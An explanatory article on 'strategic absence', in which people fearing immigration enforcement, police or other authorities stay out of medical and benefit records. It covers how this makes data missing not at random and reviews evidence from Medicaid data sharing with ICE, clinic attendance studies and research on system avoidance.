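# Strategic absence from data and what models infer about people who hide

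## What strategic absence is, and why missing people can mislead a model

Strategic absence means staying out of a record, or withholding part of it, because of how someone might later use it. This matters when statisticians or machine-learning models learn about people from data, because the people who stay out tend to differ from those who stay in, often in the respects the data is meant to describe.

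A pregnant woman living in the United States without legal status sits in a hospital clinic with an application for Emergency Medicaid. Medicaid is the public insurance program for people on low incomes, and Emergency Medicaid repays hospitals for emergency and pregnancy care of immigrants whom Medicaid does not otherwise cover. The form asks for her home address. For more than a decade, hospitals and states assured patients like her that immigration officers would not see it. But KFF Health News' *With ICE Using Medicaid Data, Hospitals and States Are in a Bind* reports that in 2025 the federal agency that oversees Medicaid agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) direct access to a database of enrollees' addresses. A judge narrowed the access in 22 states that December, but the ruling protects only citizens and lawful residents, so it does not help her. Joffe-Block's *ICE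 shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that court filings have since shown that officials improperly shared data about millions of people. If she gives her address, the program can pay for the birth, but immigration officers may learn where she lives.

She can leave the line blank, walk out, or never come. She can stay home for a month until she has no choice but to come, and then her first record will show her much sicker than she was during that month. She can apply for herself and leave her husband off the list of household members. Or she can leave fewer records, for example by paying cash at a clinic that bills no insurer.

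Survey statisticians would classify these choices as either unit nonresponse, where a whole person or household is missing from the data, or item nonresponse, where a single answer is missing from an otherwise complete record. The blank address is item nonresponse. The husband is unit nonresponse, and his absence is hard to detect because the household's form looks complete. Interviewers who work from a list of addresses know which households didn't respond, but a clinic has no list of the people who thought about coming but didn't.

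A false address differs from strategic absence because the record holds a value, but the wrong one. People who resist surveillance both withhold information and falsify it. Marx's *A Tack in the Shoe and Taking off the Shoe* cites work on biometric surveillance in which some people interrupt the flow of information from the body and others alter its timing or coding. Only interruptions, and delays that keep something out of the record, count as strategic absence.

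### Other reasons for a gap

A rough test for strategic absence is whether the person would appear in the data if she were certain that the record could be used only for its stated purpose. Someone who lacks internet access would still be missing from a clinic's video appointments, whatever the clinic promised about confidentiality. Under censorship, the person did speak, or would have, but somebody else removed or blocked the record. Other data are missing because nobody tried to collect them. If a form has no line for occupation, a researcher can't tell from it who would have refused to fill one in. Some of the absence that does pass the test is what the sociologist Sarah Brayne calls system avoidance, in which people who have had contact with the criminal justice system keep away from institutions that hold formal records.

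Real cases are messier than the test. KFF Health News' *‘A Fear Pandemic’*, from August 2025, describes a 71-year-old woman in California, without legal status, who skipped a specialist's appointment because she was too afraid to take the bus. She was avoiding arrest on the way, not the clinic's files, so a better privacy policy would not have brought her in. A telephone or video appointment might have worked, although it would still have left a record with the clinic. But her absence affects an analysis of the clinic's data in the same way as a refusal to be on file, because it depends on a fact about her that the data do not contain.

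That dependence is why it helps to separate the causes. Lack of an internet connection tends to be related to income and location, which an analyst often knows, while fear of exposure is related to what the person is hiding.

### Rubin's three classes

Statisticians track gaps in data with a response indicator, R. For a given person and item, R = 1 if the record holds the value and R = 0 if it does not. The value exists in both cases, so the woman has an address even if the clinic doesn't have it. The probability that R = 1 is her response propensity, and whether the gaps mislead a model depends on what affects that probability.

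In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin asked when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps in a dataset and work only with the observed values. Until then, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts commonly assumed that gaps arose completely at random. Rubin's paper led to a scheme with three classes of missing data, each defined by a condition on P(R | observed, missing), the probability of a pattern of gaps R given the observed and missing values.

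- Missing completely at random (MCAR): P(R | observed, missing) = P(R). The gaps have nothing to do with anyone's values. A clerk loses a stack of forms behind a cabinet.
- Missing at random (MAR): P(R | observed, missing) = P(R | observed). The gaps may depend on facts in the data, but once those are fixed, the missing values make no further difference. Suppose that younger patients skip the address line more often and the clinic has everyone's age. If patients of the same age skip it regardless of where they live, the addresses are MAR.
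- Missing not at random (MNAR): P(R | observed, missing) still depends on the missing values after the observed ones are taken into account. Patients leave a question about immigration status blank more often when the true answer is dangerous, and nothing else in the file accounts for it.

The name MAR is misleading because it allows gaps with a very strong pattern. *Missing data in ecology*, a review, suggests that the word "random" may be part of why people misunderstand it. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that Rubin's 1976 paper never mentions MCAR. It also finds that Rubin's MAR condition covers only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The formulas above follow the later usage.

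A line of algebra shows what MAR buys. Let Y be the value that may be missing and X the facts that the clinic has for everyone. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y | X, R = 1) = P(Y | X) × P(R = 1 | X, Y) / P(R = 1 | X).

The left side describes the people who answered. The first term on the right describes everybody with the same X, which is what the analyst wants to know. Under MAR, the fraction after it equals 1, because the chance of answering does not depend on Y once X is fixed. The analyst can then legitimately fill in missing answers using those of similar people who responded. Rubin showed that standard likelihood and Bayesian methods can also ignore the missingness process under MAR, provided that the parameters governing the gaps are distinct from those governing the data. Under MNAR, the fraction is above 1 for values that people readily disclose and below 1 for values that they hide, so the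 recorded answers make the disclosed values look more common than they are and the hidden values less common.

### What fear does to the data

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients who are alike in everything it has recorded about them, such as age group, language and district. It asks each of them about immigration status, and 800 answer while 200 leave the question blank.

| Immigration status | Answered | Left blank, if fear drives the blanks | Left blank, if status makes no difference |
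|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 720 | 80 | 180 |
| At risk of deportation | 80 | 120 | 20 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 200 |

Suppose fear makes at-risk patients less likely to answer, which is MNAR. Of 1,000 patients, 800 have secure status and answer 90% of the time, and 200 are at risk and answer 40% of the time. The true share at risk is 20%, but only 10% of the patients who answer are at risk. Now suppose instead that the true share is 10% and every patient has an 80% chance of answering, whatever their status. The share among those who answer is again 10%, which is now correct, so the blanks are harmless.

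In both cases the clinic sees 720 answers of one kind, 80 of the other and 200 blanks, so it cannot tell from its files which case is true. The counts fit any share from 8%, if everyone who left a blank has a secure status, to 28%, if everyone who left a blank has a risky one. A larger clinic would have the same problem, since the proportions would not change. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) states that when nothing restricts how the gaps arise, consistent estimation, meaning estimation whose error shrinks toward zero as the data grow, is in general impossible.

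More elaborate models have the same problem. In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) start from any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data. They keep what the model implies about the recorded values and replace only its account of the missing ones, which the data never constrained. The new version fits the records exactly as well as the old one but predicts different missing values.

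*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) qualifies the 2008 result by explaining that the replacement is itself MAR only under a further condition. An older construction by Robins and Gill gives an MAR explanation for any observed data whose values come from a finite list, but it generally has to assume a different population. The table is an example, with 200 people at risk in one version and 100 in the other. To rule out either version, an analyst has to go outside the records, either by making an assumption about the population or about how people decide to answer, or by getting more information about the people who left the question blank.

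The claim that fear usually produces MNAR data rests on an argument about causes, which no test on the data can replace. An answer is dangerous because of its content, so the chance of getting an answer depends on what it would have been. If the rest of the file predicted the content perfectly, the gaps would still be MAR, but then there would be little point in hiding it.

The problem also affects values that people do not mind disclosing, such as blood sugar. Suppose patients at risk of deportation skip visits and also have more untreated diabetes. The readings the clinic lacks are then worse, on average, than the ones it has. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to check for this problem. The method is to draw a diagram of what causes what, then look for a route that the recorded variables leave open between a missing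 value and the gaps in the data. Here the route runs from blood sugar back to immigration status and then to the missed visit. Recording everyone's immigration status would close the route, but these patients will not disclose theirs.

In this account, MAR is always relative to a chosen set of variables, and an investigator has to defend it by explaining what produces the gaps. Sometimes they can. If agents raid the street outside one clinic and all of its patients become equally reluctant to come, the gaps depend on which clinic a person uses, and the data may well include that. But adding more variables doesn't always help, because Mathur and colleagues show that even a fully recorded variable can introduce a new violation. They also assume that every kind of person has some chance of leaving a complete record. Someone who would never give an official an address violates that assumption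 too.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) says that MAR assumptions are rarely credible for data collected by passively observing a population. Such data include clinic files, police records and most of the text used to train language models. For records that people have reason to fear, MNAR is the sensible starting assumption, and anyone who wants to treat the gaps as harmless has to justify doing so.

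### World models and value learning

A world model is what a trained model has learned about how things are and how they are connected, which it uses to make predictions. In robotics and game-playing, the term often has a narrower meaning, also used in the survey *World Models* (2026): a compact representation of an environment that predicts how the environment may evolve. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adds an observation function that turns the world into data, such as a camera or the process of writing and collecting product reviews.

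A network learns about the world only through that function, and strategic absence is a fault in it. A model trained on the clinic's answers could predict further answers from the same clinic very well and still be wrong about the district. The size of the error depends on how many people hide and how much they differ from those who don't. Testing the model on records held back from training would not expose the error, because the same people are missing from those records.

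Value learning is inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or words, so that a system can act on it. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) describe one family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an aim from observed behavior by assuming that the behavior is the best available way to achieve it. They note that many aims can explain the same behavior. From attendance records alone, a patient who stays home out of fear is indistinguishable from one who does not want treatment.

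## Fear of deportation and the records of clinics and insurers

Hospitals' assurances to immigrant patients rested on federal policy. In 2013, as the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces opened, ICE announced that it would not use information from health coverage applications to enforce immigration law. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees Medicaid, made a similar commitment on its website, according to *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026), a brief from the health policy research group KFF.

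In June 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services began sending ICE data about Medicaid patients. A July agreement then gave ICE direct access to the enrollee database. The agreement covers names, addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers, race and ethnicity, and KFF found no wording in it that limits ICE's access to noncitizens' data.

Twenty states sued on July 1, 2025, and two more joined later. That August, Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the use of their Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. He wrote in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the PI* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that CMS appeared to have given ICE "unfettered access" to information about every Medicaid patient in the country. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*,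 he found that several federal statutes seemed to permit or even require such disclosures. But he faulted the agencies for dropping a policy that states, providers and patients relied on without first going through a reasoned process.

The agencies then gave their reasons. ICE rescinded the 2013 policy in October, and CMS published a notice in November. On December 29, Chhabria let the core of the plan go ahead in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The order lets CMS share a patient's citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID. In the states that sued, CMS may share this information only for people living in the country unlawfully.

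ICE's memo gave "little to no weight" to the fact that people without legal status had relied on the old promise, and in the same ruling Chhabria found this reasoning sufficient under a standard that gives agencies wide discretion. CHLPI's *Medicaid Data Sharing with ICE* (2026), from a Harvard health law center, points out that the data ICE wants includes past use of Medicaid, even for emergencies. Someone who gave her address in 2019 because of the promise cannot take it back, and new applicants have good reason to doubt any new promise.

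Sharing data only about people without legal status is also hard. KFF explains that the version of the database available to researchers has no marker for them. The nearest category is patients whose Medicaid covers only emergencies, but it also includes green-card holders still in a five-year waiting period and other lawfully present immigrants. If CMS works from similar data, it can't follow the order precisely.

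In January 2026, CMS sent ICE a file of improperly shared data on millions of people, including lawful residents. It also sent a file on refugees in Minnesota that included U.S. citizens. The states asked the court in March to enforce its order. *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026) reports that the government agreed on April 30 to stop using their data for the time being. In late May, Chhabria ordered a pause that covered both new transfers and data immigration officials already held, according to *Administration Update* (Kozminski, 2026). Even so, Joffe-Block reports that CMS mistakenly sent ICE the large January file again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted that copy, searched more widely, and found that half a dozen users still had the original.

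In the most recent ruling, on September 3, 2026, Chhabria barred ICE from the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was unsure about people with temporary protection from deportation, such as Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals recipients. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he told the states and the administration to agree on how far his order reaches. These limits apply only in the 22 states that sued. In a separate New York case, a judge refused to stop the federal health department from sharing aid recipients' information with other agencies, including ICE's parent agency, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

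So the pregnant patient at the hospital clinic has a realistic fear. It is hard to establish whether enough patients like her stay away to distort the data, because visits and enrollment also fall every summer, and when people leave the country or lose eligibility. Fear of the record is also hard to separate from fear of arrest, because in January 2025, months before the data sharing began, the Department of Homeland Security rescinded the policy that had largely kept its agents out of hospitals and clinics.

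### What immigrants told surveyors

In a 2025 survey of immigrants by KFF and the *New York Times*, 14% of immigrant adults said that they or a family member had avoided medical care since January because of immigration-related concerns. The figure was 20% among parents and 48% among people who were likely undocumented. About half of all respondents (51%) were at least somewhat concerned that health officials or providers might share their information with immigration authorities. KFF collected these answers before CMS published its November notice. CHLPI reports from the same polling that 11% had left a government program for food, housing or health care because of such concerns.

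A survey addresses the rival explanations because its respondents are still in the country and give immigration as their reason. Lapsed eligibility or a seasonal drop in August visits should therefore not count. The question includes family members, so the 48% figure is not the share of undocumented people who stayed away from doctors. Several adults can answer "yes" because the same relative was afraid to seek care. The question also treats a skipped dental cleaning the same as a month without insulin.

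People who fear official records may also refuse to talk to pollsters, which would probably make the figures too low. Results can also vary a lot between surveys. *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*, a brief from the Latino policy institute UCLA LPPI, cites another survey in which only 13% of likely undocumented immigrants reported avoiding routine activities, including medical care, because of worries about enforcement. Differences in wording and timing may account for some of the gap between 13% and 48%, but the gap is a reason not to put much weight on either number. The surveys are good evidence that fear keeps some people from care, but they don't reliably measure how much care people miss.

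### Enrollment in California

Administrative counts don't depend on people's willingness to answer pollsters. Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, is especially useful because by 2025 the state had opened full coverage to low-income undocumented adults. UCLA LPPI tracked this "expansion" group, which is mostly undocumented but includes some lawfully present adults.

The group grew from about 1.42 million to nearly 1.45 million in the first half of 2025. ICE arrests in California then more than tripled, to over 3,200 a month from June onward, and by December the group had shrunk to about 1.38 million. Between July and December, its enrollment fell by 4.8%, compared with 2.3% among other adults on Medi-Cal.

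UCLA LPPI uses the second group to estimate what would have happened to the first without the crackdown. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest, so that whatever affects both (seasonal patterns, for example) drops out. The brief then subtracts arrests as well:

| Part of the decline, July–December 2025 | People | Share | How UCLA LPPI estimated it |
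|---|---|---|---|
| General Medi-Cal trend | 33,400 | 48% | Applied the other adults' rate of decline to the expansion group |
| ICE arrests | 13,700 | 20% | Counted arrests of people who could have been eligible |
| Unexplained | 22,900 | 33% | Took what was left of the 70,000 |

The 22,900, about 1.6% of the expansion group, may reflect a chilling effect, which is a fall in lawful activity caused by fear of being watched or punished. UCLA LPPI says the pattern is consistent with a chilling effect but that the analysis does not establish one.

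Not everyone ICE arrested had Medi-Cal, so arrests explain less than the table suggests, and the unexplained part is larger. Other factors reduce it. The brief makes no separate allowance for people who left California voluntarily, so a man who moved back to Mexico in August counts among the 22,900, even though he isn't avoiding California's records. Rising wages may have put some people over the income limit. In May, the governor also proposed freezing Medi-Cal coverage for undocumented adults starting in 2026, and UCLA LPPI thinks this may have discouraged some of them from enrolling or renewing. The proposal could equally have made others hurry to sign up.

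The comparison group is the weakest part of the design. Difference-in-differences relies on the assumption that both groups would have moved in parallel without the crackdown, but they were already diverging. In the first half of the year, the expansion group grew by 1.9% while the other adults declined by 1.3%. If that divergence would otherwise have continued, the crackdown's true effect is larger than the brief's estimate. But the growth might have stopped anyway if it was only temporary because the program was new.

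Among enrollees aged 26 to 49, the decline was 5.5% for Latinos and 6.0% for everyone else. UCLA LPPI takes this to mean that the losses extended across ethnic groups. Fear could explain this pattern, since undocumented people from anywhere can fear deportation, but so could an administrative problem with the program itself.

### Missed appointments in Minneapolis

Appointment records can show changes within weeks, which makes them useful for studying short, intense crackdowns. In the winter of 2025–26, the Department of Homeland Security and ICE ran Operation Metro Surge in Minnesota. *Pediatric Outpatient Care After Operation Metro Surge in Minneapolis* (Jayawardena, Fate and colleagues, 2026) examined two general pediatrics practices at a children's hospital with campuses in Minneapolis and St. Paul, comparing 15,611 appointments during the operation with 113,934 from before it.

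Hispanic patients missed 31.3% of their appointments between early December and mid-February, up from 20.7% in the same weeks of the previous two years. Among Spanish-speaking families the rate rose from 18.9% to 34.1%, and among families who needed an interpreter, it rose from 18.4% to 28.1%. Requests to reschedule well-child visits increased by 51%.

The baseline covers the same weeks of the year, so ordinary winter illness and holidays cannot explain the rise. Jayawardena and colleagues also used an interrupted time series, projecting the earlier trend and seasonal pattern forward, and found that missed appointments exceeded the projection. Lost eligibility is a poor explanation for such an abrupt change in children's attendance.

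Departure is harder to rule out. A family that booked in November and left the state in December has a missed appointment in these records, just like a family hiding at home. The study also counts only booked appointments. A mother who decided in January not to call the clinic doesn't add to the 31.3%, so the figure could understate avoidance. But some missed appointments may only have delayed care. A family that asked for a later date may have come in March, which would leave a gap of a few months in the clinic's records.

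This is the clearest evidence from the recent crackdown that an enforcement operation changes who shows up. It is weak evidence of fear of the record itself, because parents may have stayed away to avoid being arrested on the way, like the woman in California who was afraid to take the bus.

### When patients switch to video visits

*Changes in Outpatient and Telehealth Visits Among Undocumented Patients* compares January to June 2025 with the same months of 2024, using about 367,000 visits in a public safety-net health system. The study, published in the University of California's repository, counted all outpatient visits as well as missed ones, and its results are much less dramatic.

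In both years, patients whom the researchers classified as likely undocumented completed in-person visits at a rate 15% higher than patients with likely legal status. Their rate fell in 2025, by 12% in March and 7% in June compared with the same months the year before. The decreases in other months were not statistically significant. The share of their visits conducted by telehealth (video or telephone) grew by 12%, while it shrank by 5% among patients with likely legal status.

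Over the whole half-year, these patients had about as many visits as before, but more of them took place by phone or video. The estimated ratio of 2025 visits to 2024 visits was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.02, so a fall of more than about 1% is hard to reconcile with the data. An analyst who had looked only at in-person attendance in March would have concluded that visits had fallen by an eighth.

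A patient who switches to video visits still appears in the records, with a date, a complaint and perhaps a new prescription, but nobody draws her blood or weighs her over a video link. The gap in the data changes from unit nonresponse, where the whole person is missing, to item nonresponse, where only some of her measurements are. A model that treats a missing blood test as a sign that the doctor saw no need for one will be wrong about her.

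The safety-net study counted visits rather than people, so its total could have stayed the same if some patients disappeared while others came more often. Its data also end in June 2025, the month in which CMS began sending data to ICE and arrests in California jumped. They therefore cannot show how patients responded to the data sharing, and they cover only the beginning of the wave of arrests that UCLA LPPI studied. The result is compatible with the one from Minneapolis, where Jayawardena and colleagues measured missed and rescheduled appointments rather than the total amount of care. Still, the safety-net study is the only one of these analyses that counts visits across channels, and it found no overall loss. Any drop the other studies report may partly reflect patients switching to care that those studies' data don't cover.

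### Avoiding the insurer but not the hospital

Patients can also keep coming in person but change who pays. The best example dates from 2018, when the first Trump administration announced that it would expand the "public charge" rule. The rule lets officials refuse permanent residence to an immigrant who seems likely to depend on certain government benefits, and the expansion would count more kinds of benefits. *Self-Pay Emergency Department Visits by Undocumented Patients After 2018 Public Charge Announcement* examines visits to the emergency departments of safety-net hospitals in Los Angeles after the announcement.

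Likely undocumented patients made the same average number of emergency visits before and after the announcement. But about 1,755 visits shifted from Emergency Medicaid to self-pay, so hospitals billed patients for care that Medicaid might have covered in full. Self-pay visits began rising soon after the announcement and peaked in August 2019. Among U.S.-born patients, a smaller rise began only in mid-2019. The hospitals billed about $9.95 million for the shifted visits but probably lost closer to $0.5 million in revenue, because Medicaid pays far less than the list price.

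This is closer to strategic absence in the strict sense than anything in the 2025 data. The patients came to the hospital, which people afraid of arrest would have avoided, but they kept the visit out of the government's records at the risk of a bill that averaged $5,670. People who had left the country would not have come at all, and a seasonal pattern would not produce a rise lasting more than a year. Loss of eligibility doesn't fit well either, since the announcement did not take Emergency Medicaid away from anyone. The average number of visits per patient would probably miss people who stopped coming altogether, so the study can't rule out that some did.

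A hospital's own files would now show a steady flow of emergency visits by immigrants in Los Angeles, while Medicaid claims for the same patients would show a decline. A researcher or model with only the claims might well infer that these immigrants had become healthier or moved away.

### Guessing who is undocumented

Hospitals generally don't record whether patients are undocumented, so both of these studies of safety-net patients had to infer it. The 2025 study classified patients as likely undocumented if their main language was not English and their file had no Social Security number, and as likely to have legal status if they spoke English and their file had a number. Spanish speakers with a number and English speakers without one fall into neither group.

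The rule will misclassify some people. A newly arrived spouse with a valid visa may not have a Social Security number yet, while somebody who overstayed a work visa may well have one. If these errors have nothing to do with fear, they mostly make the measured effect smaller than the true one. Suppose that only three quarters of the "likely undocumented" patients lack legal status, that everyone in the group used to keep appointments equally often, and that only those without status changed their behavior. A measured drop of 12% in kept appointments would then mean a drop of 16% among the patients without status.

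But the errors may well be related to fear. A missing Social Security number can mean that the patient has none, or that she has one and would rather not give it. As more people withhold their numbers, the rule classifies more of them as undocumented, so the group in 2025 may no longer resemble the group in 2024. The label the researchers use to study hiding therefore depends partly on the hiding itself.

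Other proxies have a similar problem. In *Trends in Emergency Department Visits Among Undocumented Patients*, Salhi, Rapaport and colleagues (2026) note that language is a common proxy for legal status, and they add a more specific one, coverage by MassHealth Limited, a Massachusetts emergency insurance product open to undocumented patients. Coverage probably identifies undocumented patients more accurately than language does. But if patients in Boston respond to fear as those in Los Angeles did, by dropping public insurance and paying for themselves, they will no longer be counted under this proxy. Visits by undocumented patients would then appear to fall even if all of them kept coming. Comparing results under several proxies can reveal this problem, because dropping insurance doesn't change the language a patient speaks.

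### Evidence from earlier crackdowns

Unlike most recent researchers, economists who studied earlier crackdowns could compare places as well as months, because enforcement had increased at different times, or by different amounts, in different parts of the country.

Tara Watson's *Inside the Refrigerator* (2014) compares Medicaid participation among the children of noncitizens as federal immigration enforcement varied across places and years around the 1996 welfare reform. Participation fell where enforcement intensified, even among children who were citizens. Watson attributes most of the decline in immigrants' use of Medicaid in those years to a concurrent spike in enforcement rather than to the welfare law, which many observers had blamed.

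In *Fear and the Safety Net*, Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang studied how Hispanic citizens responded to Secure Communities, a program that checked the immigration status of anyone local police arrested. They used the program's rollout, which began in 2008 and reached counties at different dates. After the program arrived, fewer Hispanic citizens took up food stamps or health coverage under the Affordable Care Act. The declines were larger in households that mixed citizens and noncitizens, and smaller in "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities.

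These designs handle the rival explanations better than a before-and-after comparison. A bad season or a national recession affects counties whether or not the program has reached them yet. Citizens cannot lose eligibility over their immigration status. Because both studies rely on household surveys, a family that has left the country drops out of the sample and doesn't count as having declined benefits.

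If ICE deports the parent who handled the paperwork, a citizen child can lose coverage without anybody being afraid. Enforcement may also change a household's income and so its need for benefits. And the estimates come from a government survey, which the most frightened households may not have answered. But the effect grows with the number of noncitizens at home and weakens where local officials cooperate less. Fear would produce that pattern, which is hard to explain by paperwork or income alone.

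The results for citizens matter most to anyone trying to correct the data. *Proof of Citizenship at the Point of Care*, a study of immigrants in California, describes the same kind of withdrawal among people who are eligible for care, and suggests one way it can happen: a receptionist asks for a Social Security number or proof of status, and a patient who worries about exposing a relative leaves without seeing a doctor. Even if a hospital knew every patient's legal status, it could not explain that patient's absence, because the status that matters is the relative's. Medicaid's files often lack this information because states are not allowed to require applicants to give the immigration status of family members who are not applying.

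## Fear of police, fraud investigators and child protection

An immigrant who skips an appointment may be avoiding the clinic's files or the agents outside, and attendance records rarely show which. Comparing institutions that keep records with institutions that mostly don't is one way to separate the two. Brayne (2014) made that comparison in *Surveillance and System Avoidance* for young Americans who had had contact with the criminal justice system, from a police stop to time in prison.

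Hospitals, banks, employers and schools ask people to identify themselves and keep detailed files on them, often because the law requires it. Churches and volunteer groups may keep records too, but people can usually take part without showing identification. People who distrust all institutions, or whose lives are too chaotic for regular commitments, should be missing from both kinds of organization, while people afraid of leaving a trail for the police should be missing only from hospitals, banks, employers and schools.

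Most of the data came from Add Health, a national survey that followed American adolescents into adulthood. Among its 15,170 respondents aged 18 to 26, 19% reported some contact with the criminal justice system. For 8.5% of the sample, that contact went no further than a police stop, and only 1.2% had served time. The data on changes in bank account ownership came from the NLSY97, a similar survey of about 9,000 people.

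| What respondents lacked | Adjusted odds ratio | Matched pairs: with contact / without | Odds ratio for change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care they thought they needed | 1.31 | 32% / 28% | 1.48 |
| A checking account | 1.19 | 41% / 30% | 1.90 |
| Work or school (work only, over time) | 1.31 | 16% / 13% | 1.41 |
| Volunteer work | 0.91 (n.s.) | 75% / 75% (n.s.) | 0.92 (n.s.) |
| Religious activities | 1.08 (n.s.) | 84% / 82% (n.s.) | 1.07 (n.s.) |

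An odds ratio above 1 means that people with criminal justice contact were more likely to go without, and "n.s." marks results that are not statistically significant. The adjusted figures account for people's backgrounds and self-reported drug use, theft and violence. The matched pairs compare people who had at least an arrest with similar people who did not. The last column shows changes in the same people between interviews, so a stable trait such as lifelong recklessness cannot explain those changes.

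These effects are moderate. An odds ratio of 1.31 turns a 22% chance of going without care into about 27%. Brayne also gives adjusted probabilities of 22% and 30%, but the smaller estimate of the effect is safer, because the gap between those probabilities is larger than the odds ratio implies and the matched pairs differ by only four points.

The two kinds of institution also differ less sharply than the labels in the table suggest. The adjusted odds ratios for bank accounts (1.19) and religious activities (1.08) are only about one standard error apart, which could easily be chance. Among the matched pairs, only bank accounts clearly differ from religious activities. The strongest evidence for the contrast comes from following the same people over time, where all three gaps are clearly larger than the gap for religious activities.

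Neither survey asked people why they stayed away. A young man without a job after an arrest may be avoiding payrolls, or employers may have turned him down. Brayne replies that doctors can't refuse patients over a criminal record and that only fraud-related convictions can stop someone from opening a checking account. Respondents whom the police had stopped but never arrested also had 33% higher odds of going without medical care, although they were no more likely to lack a bank account. More serious contact did not reliably mean more avoidance. When Brayne compared different people at one point in time, having been in jail or prison had only a small, non-significant association with missed care. But when she followed the same people over time, incarceration was associated with 59% higher odds of missing care.

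Brayne points out that Add Health is itself an institution that keeps records. The people most determined to stay out of records have probably dropped out of the survey, which would make the estimates too low. Others stayed but refused to answer questions about their own crimes. Brayne kept them in the analysis with a marker for the refusal, and the results barely changed.

### Avoidance and activism

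Earlier ethnographies had described avoidance among Black and Latino men in segregated neighborhoods. Remster and Kramer (2018), in *Race, space, and surveillance*, used Add Health to test whether avoidance was specific to these men, and found that criminal justice contact was associated with avoidance among all men in the sample. They found little evidence that reactions varied by place, although a summary on The Society Pages describes avoidance as somewhat stronger in mostly minority communities. Brayne used the same survey, so this isn't an independent replication, but it suggests that adjusting for race and neighborhood would not be enough to correct records that are missing these people.

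Remster and Kramer also found that men of color with criminal justice contact were more likely to volunteer than white men with such contact, and that low-level contact was associated with more activism among all men. According to The Society Pages, the measures of activism included attending political rallies and contacting government officials.

This complicates Brayne's argument, because volunteering was one of the two activities that fear of records was not supposed to affect. If police contact makes some people withdraw from everything and others volunteer in protest, the two effects could cancel out and leave no visible change. In that case, religious activities are the better comparison. The activism also means that a person can disappear from one set of records and show up in another. For example, someone who stops seeing a doctor may send a city council a signed letter about the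 police.

### When the sickest people stay away

The damage to the data depends on which people are missing. Kerrison and Sewell (2020), in *Negative illness feedbacks*, linked a telephone survey of 2,920 adults, nearly all in Philadelphia, to police data on their zip codes. They calculated how often stops in each zip code included a frisk and examined how this rate related to emergency department visits.

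People in fair or poor health normally visit emergency departments more often than healthier people do. That difference was smaller in areas with more frisking (interaction rate ratio 0.923, 95% confidence interval 0.891 to 0.957). Healthier people's visits did not vary with frisking. If fear explains the pattern, hospital records from heavily policed areas are missing visits from people in fair or poor health, and a model trained on those records would underestimate how much illness there is in those areas.

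The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show that frisking came first. Areas with a lot of frisking also differ in many ways that a few controls for education and poverty won't capture. Still, fear of the emergency room has some basis. Kerrison and Sewell cite fieldwork in which police officers stationed at a hospital worked to thin out the waiting list.

Carbonaro (2022), in *System avoidance and social isolation*, used data from 12,016 Add Health respondents to examine the reverse relationship, in which avoidance makes people ill. The results suggest that police stops may worsen health partly through avoidance. Women were more likely than men to show both avoidance and poor health after police contact. The people missing from a clinic's files may therefore have been sicker to begin with and become sicker because they stayed away.

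Police contact can also add people to health records. *Associations between sex work laws and sex workers' health*, a systematic review, cites a study in India in which sex workers arrested in the past year had 74% higher odds of attending a clinic for sexually transmitted infections. In China, where the authorities require HIV testing after detention, a history of arrest was associated with more testing and fear of arrest with less, though the result for fear could be due to chance. In Canada, sex workers who feared the police were more likely to avoid health care. An analyst who uses arrest history as a stand-in for fear could therefore get the direction of fear's effect on health care use wrong.

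People may also choose care that keeps fewer records about them. *Associations between police harassment and distrust in and reduced access to healthcare*, a study of Black sexual minority men, suggests that some may go to an emergency department because it holds less of their history than a regular doctor does. This is conjecture, and Kerrison and Sewell found the opposite of what it would predict among sick people in Philadelphia. Lacking insurance or a regular doctor would also lead people to use emergency departments.

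Sometimes people avoid a medical test because the result itself could put them at legal risk. *Insidious systems*, a review of research on Black youth in Canada, cites a study of young African migrants in Ottawa that found the criminalization of HIV non-disclosure was a significant barrier to testing. Without a test, neither the patient nor the clinic has a diagnosis on record.

### Avoidance or paperwork

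In *Bounded Engagement and Institutional Interdependency*, Denver, Navarro and Brunson (2026) asked people for their reasons, which the surveys had not done. They interviewed 97 adults in Massachusetts who had spent at least a year in a state prison or county facility. Nearly all (98%) were using formal medical care, not counting emergency room visits, but only 59% used a formal bank or credit union, and 31% had a formal job.

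Few of them gave avoidance as a reason. Of the 40 people without a formal bank account, most described having too little money for the minimum balance, old debts to a bank, or no identification. Sociologists call such obstacles administrative burdens, meaning the time, knowledge and stress it takes to get something a person is allowed to have. Only a handful said they feared the government would seize money for child support or other debts. Of the 67 people without formal work, more than two thirds were looking for a job, about to start one or in training.

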